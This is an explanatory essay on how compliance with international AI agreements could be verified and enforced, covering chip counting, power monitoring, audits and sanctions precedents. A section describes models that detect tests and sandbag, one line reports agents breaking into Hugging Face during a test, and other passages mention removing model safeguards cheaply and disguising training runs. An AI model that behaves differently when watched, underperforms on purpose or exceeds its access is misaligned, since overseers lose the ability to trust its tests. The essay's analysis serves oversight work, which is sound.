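Trained people are scarce in all these systems. ICAO (2025) lists between 14 and 29 auditors for each of six technical areas, and counts some of them more than once. IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They need to know a plant well enough to notice when something is missing, and many people with that knowledge could earn more in the industry.

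States accept inspections more readily if they can protect their secrets. Under the chemical weapons treaty's rules on *managed access*, a state facing a challenge inspection can cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is not a weapon. The Additional Protocol has similar provisions. Managed access works best when inspectors want to confirm something specific, such as the absence of a listed chemical, and worst when they do not know what they are looking for.

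AI safety institutes mostly test models by agreement with developers, so they are closer to a WHO Joint External Evaluation (JEE) team than to IAEA inspectors. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so nobody could detect copies by checking for missing stock, as a nuclear plant does with plutonium. The chips that run the models are physical, however, and inspectors could count them if governments gave them the right to enter data centres.

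## Could compliance with an AI agreement be verified?

Compute, the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run models, is frontier AI's nearest equivalent to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors count. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They thought governments could already verify agreements to pool resources. They were pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons even after five years, because these weapons move around and armed forces keep them secret.

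### What each rule leaves behind

| What an agreement might require | Trace | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the size of training runs | Chips, electricity and weeks of running time | A count of chips and evidence of what they were doing |
| No use of AI for a banned purpose, such as mass hacking | Prompts and answers in the operator's logs | Access to the logs, or devices that record the traffic |
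| Tests before release | The results and the tested model | Proof that the developer tested the model it released |
| Protection of weights against theft | Access records and staff routines | Visits and interviews |

An agreement could limit the number of calculations used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compared would start regulation at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban runs above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

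The choice of limit affects how easily inspectors could enforce it. Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of measurement, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would take 29 days to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, and 1,000 chips would take about 290 days. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips could reach it in a month.

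When a model is tested before release, inspectors have to make sure that the developer releases the same model that was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests running the tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that can prove which code and weights it is running without revealing them. The paper warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

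### Few factories and few owners

Compute is easier to track than data or algorithms, partly because few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in this supply chain involve one to three companies, whereas between six and 59 companies make each of the nuclear-related goods under export control.

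Ownership is concentrated too. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about nine-tenths of the computing power in known large AI clusters. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of the regions where cloud companies rent out AI chips, with 49 in China and the United States and 52 in the rest of the world. Inspectors could therefore start with a small number of factories, companies and governments.

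Under a chip registry, each chip would get an identifier at the factory, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Existing chips are harder to register because many have already changed hands. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might still have no known owner, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

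Chips can also help verify their own location. In a location check, a server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing such a system. Location checks would not work for chips in a warehouse or a shipping crate, and someone who tampered with the servers or the connection could falsify the results.

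Researchers disagree on how ready this method is. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that governments could introduce in about a year, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates location tracking with secure hardware as low in readiness, meaning it lacks even a working prototype. They probably disagree mainly because a simple software check might catch smugglers but not a government that can take chips apart and copy their secret keys.

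### Entering the data centre

Inspectors can visit a site and check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips against the registry. Governments could start immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but invasive and expensive. They also describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling chips to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Inspectors therefore have to check that the machines run as well as read the labels.

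Live video costs less than a visit, but AI can now produce convincing fake footage, so inspectors would have to ask staff to do unexpected things on camera. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring an owner to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had sent those chips abroad would struggle to meet the deadline. The owner would disclose less about the site than during a visit, but embassy staff would need training to recognise fake chips.

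Inspectors can count chips correctly and still not know what the chips are computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore require continuous checks on how chips are used at declared sites. If inspectors could not tell whether the work was allowed, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This rule would give the operator a strong reason to cooperate, but it could also stop harmless work until checking methods improved.

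### Finding sites that nobody declared

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

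Electricity records become less useful for the same reason. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but governments can deliberately hide sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

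The draft treaty would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster near that threshold is roughly 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably recognise, so inspectors would have to find it through sales records, informants or spies.

### The rhythm of a training run

Electricity use can also show what a known site is doing. During training, chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Power use is less regular during inference, when a model is answering users.

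*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect this rhythm. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, so a site that followed the rules would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods.

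The detector works better when it judges a whole day at once instead of five minutes. The team tried eight ways of disguising training, and only one defeated the detector in most five-minute periods. Over a day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 200 sites would get one false alarm about every five days, which they could investigate. In small-scale trials, training disguised this way also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result.

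The power data were simulated, and other jobs with a regular cycle could set off the detector. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, but from a single chip running a very small model. The software learned the chip's current pattern during permitted work and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

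The weak point is the recording the software learns from. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the software may treat training as permitted and never raise an alarm. Inspectors can check for this by running a known training job, which should set off the alarm, but in Kimpson's tests this did not expose every corrupted recording.

### Devices that read the work itself

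Power meters reveal little about a developer's code or data. Equipment that reveals more would let inspectors check more, but it would also give them more secrets to leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Operators could fit some versions to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking digital fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. These would provide raw evidence of how the cluster was used, which inspectors would need to analyze further to decide whether that use was allowed.

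Checks built into the chips could reveal the most. H100 chips already count their operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these counters weak evidence against a dishonest operator because Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper came out, the meters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. A government would also have to trust chips designed by a company in a rival country.

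### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors could check an operator's account of a training run by repeating some of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and records which data it used in between. It gives inspectors a code calculated from each snapshot, so that it cannot change the snapshots later.
2. Inspectors choose some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
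3. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the developer's snapshots.
4. Inspectors add up the chip time that the verified work needed and compare it with the time that was available.

If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of the intervals, inspectors who repeated 300 intervals would have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one false one. The inspectors would not need to see the model, because the trusted computer could report only whether the results matched. But rival governments would first have to build a data centre that neither could secretly control, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

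The last step can leave a lot of chip time unexplained. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a month. If the checks account for 95 per cent, 15,000 chip-days remain, enough for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. That is well below the EU's threshold, but a government that could combine the unexplained time from 200 such sites could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

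### People who know

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes among the methods closest to ready for use, because they need no new technology. A programme would give employees a confidential way to contact inspectors and protect them from punishment. It would also limit what they could hand over, to prevent anyone from using it to pass on trade secrets. Employees can report breaches that meters would miss, such as a hidden site or careless protection of model weights.

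How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, inspectors have an 87 per cent chance of finding out. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A government that chooses loyal staff and punishes leaks harshly can lower the chance much further. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies, although some people lie convincingly.

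The lead times below are rough and are based on Avellar and Grunewald for registries and location checks, Scher and Thiergart for network devices, Ansari for chips, and Harack and colleagues for repeated work.

| Method | Readiness and lead time | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | About a year to set up | Who owns each chip and where it should be |
| Location checks | About a year, or longer for protection against states | Roughly where a working chip is |
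| Site visits | Possible now | The number of chips, the layout and the equipment |
| Satellite images | Possible now for sites above about 10 megawatts | That a site exists, and its approximate size |
| Power meters | Ready for measuring total use; detecting training still needs trials at real sites | How heavily and in what rhythm the chips work |
| Network devices | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it | Potentially models and data, unless the device hides them |
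| Checks built into chips | Five and a half to eight years until widespread | Up to a full record of what the chips did |
| Repeating samples of work | A few years of intense effort, including a trusted data centre | Whether the declared work really happened |
| Whistleblowers | Possible now | Whatever the staff know and may disclose |

### Forty visits to 200 sites

Inspectors will not have enough people to visit every site, so they will have to choose some at random. Suppose governments declare 200 sites, five of them are breaking the rules and inspectors visit 40. The first of the five escapes a visit with probability 160/200. If it does, the second escapes with probability 159/199, and so on. The chance of visiting at least one of them is therefore

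1 − (160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.68

or about 68 per cent. If only one site is in breach, the chance is 40/200, or 20 per cent. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, inspectors would have to visit 90 sites if five were in breach and 190 if only one was.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach when they visit. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching at least one of five offending sites falls from 68 to about 41 per cent. Repeated visits improve the chance of catching a breach that continues. If inspectors visit a new random sample of 40 sites each year, they have a 49 per cent chance of visiting a single offending site within three years. But a training run may last only a few months, so it could be over before they arrive. Inspectors can use power meters and other continuous checks to decide which sites to visit first.

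Even if inspectors visited all 200 declared sites, they would have no chance of finding a breach at an undeclared 201st. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever route inspectors watch least. Better checks at declared sites therefore bring little benefit once hiding a site becomes the safer way to cheat.

### Smaller runs, scattered chips and published weights

Counting chips works best while dangerous models need many chips in a few places, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability halved every year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years, and satellites would probably miss the site. Governments could lower the legal limit, but they would then have to monitor many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses.

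Developers can also split a training run across several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, so this does not show that they could be trained this way. Harack and colleagues still assume that distributed frontier training will become practical, and conclude that inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Registries would still work because they track chips wherever they are.

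Open weights also weaken compute limits, because once a developer has published a model, other people can run or modify it without repeating the expensive training. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Monitoring power use would not detect such a small job. An agreement would therefore have to require tests before anyone publishes the weights of a powerful model.

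Chip production could also spread to more companies and countries. Ansari warns that today's concentration may last only about as long as it takes to develop and install the strongest hardware checks. A chip registry is only modestly difficult to build, but it is urgent because inspectors may later have to find every chip sold without a record.

### Examiners inside the companies

Barnett and colleagues also propose that governments require developers to host outside auditors in their offices, much like compliance monitors in the finance industry. The auditors would assess what the company's models can do and whether the company follows the rules. They could see unfinished models and unpublished test results, which power monitoring can't reveal. Barnett and colleagues rate this method's readiness as medium because it would take significant effort to implement.

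Audits can vary widely in depth. Ansari describes a scale with four levels of assurance. At the top level, auditors would visit at short notice, test samples of hardware to destruction and watch continuously for signs of deception. The scale's developers say its highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Some outside organisations already evaluate models by agreement with developers. METR, a non-profit, has done so for Anthropic and OpenAI. Such voluntary access falls well short of verification between states, because developers can limit or withdraw it and other governments gain no right to information.

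A company has good reason to keep trade secrets out of an auditor's published report, but a foreign government could not tell whether a redacted passage concealed a trade secret or a breach of the agreement. A treaty could require resident examiners to report to an international body and set rules on what the company may withhold.

### When the model suspects a test

A government can verify that a developer ran the required test on the right model and still learn little about how the model will behave outside the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is still at an early stage, so inspectors may be unable to verify many important properties of a model even if the testing is secure. One difficulty, which the UN's scientific panel also raised, is that some models can detect when they are being tested.

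Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 tests. If it does not detect that it is being tested, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that it would misbehave in no more than about 3 per cent of similar situations. But suppose it identifies 90 of the 100 as likely tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other ten show how it behaves when it does not detect a test, and ten good results are consistent with misbehaviour in up to about 26 per cent of such situations. Detecting a test may not change a model's behaviour, but inspectors would need to find out whether it does before relying on all 100 results.

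The same doubt applies to tests of dangerous abilities, because a model could deliberately do badly on them. Harack and colleagues list this behaviour, known as sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might also recognise a test. If inspectors questioned a public AI product, the developer could try to identify them by their prompts or internet addresses and send back misleading answers.

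Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, though a more capable model may still distinguish them from real use. Baker and colleagues suggest also evaluating what models produce in actual use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Inspectors would then need access to what customers typed, or a trusted computer that could examine the records without showing them to anyone.

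## What happens to a country that breaks the rules, and which penalties work?

Once inspectors have found a breach, other governments can help the offender to comply, punish it or do nothing. Punishment usually harms the countries that impose it too. A trade ban, for example, hurts exporters on both sides.

### Do states break promises on purpose?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that many breaches are not deliberate. A government does not have to sign a treaty that goes against its interests, and once it has signed, officials tend to follow the rules as a matter of routine. They admitted that nobody can prove this with statistics. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the breaches against the compliance.

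They blamed most breaches on unclear treaties, on governments that lack the means to comply, and on economic or social changes outside a government's control. They proposed settling disagreements about what a treaty means, providing money and expertise, and making each country's conduct visible to the others. They thought sanctions were expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful value. Elsewhere they called the effort to write sanctions into treaties "largely a waste of time" (quoted in *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement*, 2006).

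Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states comply so often because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They compared treaties to a school orchestra, which can rehearse less and still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music, so few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention a similar case, in which members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

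Downs and his co-authors call a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating for one year, and its partners then stop cooperating for *n* years, which costs it *c* each year. The threat deters cheating if

*G* < *c* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ)

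where *δ* is the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. If *δ* is 0.95, a two-year punishment works as long as *G* is less than about 1.85 times *c*. A permanent one works up to 19 times *c*, and beyond that no threat of this kind is enough. In the example that Downs and colleagues give, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. A punishment lasting two periods can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

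Some later evidence supports the view that deep treaties need enforcement. In one set of environmental agreements, deeper ones tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74, although this does not prove that enforcement makes deep treaties work. Chayes and Chayes's explanation also fits breaches of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution poorly, because the text was clear, governments had enough time, and those with more political capacity did not comply better.

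Both explanations could apply to AI, but to different rules. A small country may fail to send in incident reports because it has nobody to write them, and a fine would not help. Technical assistance would not stop a government from hiding a data centre to get round a limit on training runs.

### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, led a ten-year review of the statistical evidence on treaties, published in *PNAS* in 2022. According to his article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine.

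To compare outcomes as different as trade and torture, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. They then pooled the results and looked for features that the more effective treaties shared. They had planned to compare treaties by enforcement before seeing the data, as recorded in their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. The counts below come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

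| Field | Treaties evaluated | Treaties with enforcement | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect, and some signs of harm |

Studies found the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

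Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of four design features associated with better results. A treaty counted as having enforcement if it provided for specific sanctions, such as fines or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

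That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement, so the finding may reflect something else about those two. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, as Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Z-statistics also rise with sample size, so a small effect in a large study can have a higher z-statistic than a large effect in a small one.

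A more general difficulty is that governments choose which treaties to join. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that this makes it hard to separate a treaty's effect from the reasons for signing it, and that the statistical corrections are highly imperfect. It is also hard to measure the effect of a treaty that every country has joined, because there are no non-members to compare with the members.

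### The Montreal Protocol's ban and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a penalty with help. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-members of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing suppliers and customers. South Korea had been expanding its production of the chemicals but joined in 1992, partly because it feared losing export markets.

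Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. From 1991, richer members also paid into a fund that covered the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. By the early 2020s, the fund had approved projects worth about $4 billion. China and India, which had held out for such help, joined in 1991 and 1992.

Every country has now joined the protocol, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. Rabe (2026) calls the protocol and its amendments the gold standard of global environmental governance. The trade limits do not explain all of this success, because the fund began at almost the same time and industry found substitutes quickly. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) also credits scientists and consumer boycotts.

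Members of the Montreal Protocol have responded to breaches with both pressure and help. In 1995, Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and emissions fell again without any trade penalty. Publicity probably worked because the government had little to gain from protecting illegal factories. A government might be less willing to act against its leading AI developer.

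### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose members review one another's controls on money laundering, cannot fine a country, but it publishes two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by a deadline. FATF asks its members to take extra precautions with countries on the "black list" or impose countermeasures against them. At the end of 2025, the black list contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Most of the punishment comes from banks, which check payments to and from listed countries more closely or refuse to handle them.

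In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. FATF lists countries because they have weak institutions, which also deter investors, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical method separates the effect of listing from the effect of weak institutions. In 2016, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined records of international bank transfers and found that the number of payments into listed countries fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number going out did not change.

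Listing can also change policy. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list and completed 34 required steps before leaving it in October 2022. But banks may also cut off charities and migrants sending money home, who have no influence over the law. FATF has never listed the United States, its most powerful member, even though it gave the country the lowest possible grade in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies.

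### When American regulators downgrade a country

ICAO audits countries' aviation authorities, but the harshest penalty for failing to meet ICAO standards comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes its own assessments. If the FAA puts a country in Category 2, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under American codes. Existing flights can continue, with closer checks.

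India fell to Category 2 in January 2014, approved 75 new posts for flight inspectors and regained the top rating in April 2015. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023 and changed its aviation law during that time. Thailand took more than nine years to regain the top rating. The penalty seems to get a government's attention, but these cases don't show how soon the countries would have improved without it.

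With this method, one regulator can act alone, which avoids long negotiations over who should punish whom. It works only for a country whose market others need, and it can look self-interested. For example, American airlines could keep adding flights to Mexico while their Mexican competitors could not add routes to the United States.

### Iran and the Security Council

If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can order all countries to impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in February 2006, after inspectors had uncovered many years of secret nuclear work. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December and tightened them several times by 2010. Iran still expanded from one test chain of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 to about 19,000 centrifuges in 2013. American and European measures against its oil trade did more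 damage, cutting its oil exports roughly in half in 2012. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. If sanctions return even when a country complies, it has much less reason to go on complying.

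On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost 20 years, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

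In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the 2015 deal's "snapback" clause, which would restore UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, because the sanctions would return if the Council did nothing. The sanctions returned at the end of September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its fieldwork in Iran that month.

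Iran had already been attacked by then, so nobody can tell whether the restored sanctions would have changed its behaviour. The case does show that punishing a country can make it harder to inspect. Iran responded to pressure by restricting inspectors, and the IAEA knew less about Iran's uranium after the attacks than before them.

### No penalty for hiding an outbreak

The IHR contain no fines, lists or sanctions. The amendments that took effect in 2025 created a committee to help states apply the Regulations, but it must be non-punitive. *Navigating Hurdles*, a review of obstacles to the Pandemic Agreement, notes that many governments departed from WHO's advice during COVID-19 and restricted exports of medical supplies. It also cites a complaint that an early draft gave political leaders no clear incentives or disincentives to behave differently. Hoffman says his finding on enforcement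 is immediately relevant to both treaties.

However, a penalty for late reporting could give a government that had already missed the 24-hour deadline another reason to stay silent. Travel bans already punish countries that report promptly, as South Africa found with Omicron. It might be more useful to penalise governments that impose bans without good evidence, or to compensate the country that raised the alarm. Penalising late reports of AI incidents could discourage reporting in the same way.

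### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Several AI proposals rely on trade for enforcement. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe one that would work roughly as follows:

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which agrees minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state puts the standards into law, and its own regulator oversees developers.
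3. The organization checks each state's laws and regulator, and certifies the state if they are good enough. It does not certify companies.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those states.
5. After a transition period, a state has to enforce these trade limits to keep its own certificate.

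The fifth step is meant to stop governments from leaving the cost of punishing an offender to others, an old problem with sanctions. A government that kept trading with the offender would risk losing its own certificate. Like the snapback clause, the rule makes punishment the default, so states would have to act together to prevent it.

The scheme also leaves inspections of developers to national regulators, which makes it easier for countries with frontier developers to protect their secrets. Countries with few experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start the scheme and others could join later.

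Import bans would be hard to apply to everything made with AI. A customs officer cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem with goods made using the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided that banning those goods was not feasible. An import ban under an AI agreement would probably have to cover only AI services and products that contain a model. Even then, it could not stop people from downloading published weights.

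### A treaty that can pause a model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers would have to pause work on a model if audits did not convince AI safety institutes that its risk was acceptable. The institutes would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it at intervals during development. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used. Unlike some other proposals, this one does not exempt an international laboratory from such limits.

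The paper is less clear about who could order the pause. Its summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed provisions make states responsible for enforcing pauses. The difference would matter if foreign auditors condemned a model and its home government disagreed. None of the listed provisions penalises a government that refuses to act. The paper describes trade and shared benefits as the most promising incentives for joining, and says the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

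### Chips as leverage

A government that controls the supply of AI chips can impose a penalty without an international vote. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

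Smuggling weakens chip restrictions as a penalty. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months. Gomes also argues that restrictions push AI work into places where it is harder to monitor. The restrictions may also lose leverage over time because they give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei chips were already handling a substantial share of live traffic for one of its models.

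The present controls would also need a different purpose before they could enforce a safety agreement. China cannot get them lifted by following a safety rule, so they give it no reason to follow one. The United States would have to promise more chips in return for verified compliance and fewer after a breach. It would give up some of its lead by doing so, and China would have to believe that later presidents would keep the promise.

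### Who could punish the United States or China?

Both countries can veto sanctions in the Security Council. Because so much of the world's AI computing power is American, the United States could also harm countries that joined a boycott against it. Large economies have absorbed trade penalties before. In 1999, after the EU lost the dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year. The EU kept its ban, and in 2009 the two sides settled, with the EU agreeing to import more hormone-free American beef.

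The Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage than their size suggests because ASML and TSMC are so hard to replace. But Taiwan depends on American military support, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate against either.

If the United States or China broke the rules, the other would be the most likely to penalize it. In October 2025, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend those controls and some American restrictions for a year. Each can therefore hurt the other enough to make it negotiate. This resembles the mutual punishment in the model that Downs and his co-authors used, and it has the same weakness if either side uses the threat in unrelated disputes.

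### From states to companies

A treaty normally binds states, which then have to pass their duties on to companies through national law. Trager and his co-authors, for example, propose that states require developers to get a licence before training a model above a compute threshold. Cloud companies could refuse to serve developers without one. A regulator can then stop a dangerous project before it causes harm, and other states can hold the government responsible if it licenses developers that do not meet the agreed standards.

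Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software can claim compensation without proving negligence. Gomes points out that a company that modifies and deploys someone else's model can also be liable. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, though insurers would probably refuse to cover the largest losses.

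A government can put pressure on another country's developers by controlling access to its market. The European Commission can fine a company or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, without permission from Washington or Beijing. A developer can respond by withholding a model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty. The EU also has less power over models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have come too late. A licence for training could cover such models earlier, but usually only the government that hosts the developer or its data centres could issue or refuse one.

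## Which countries and companies are willing to take part?

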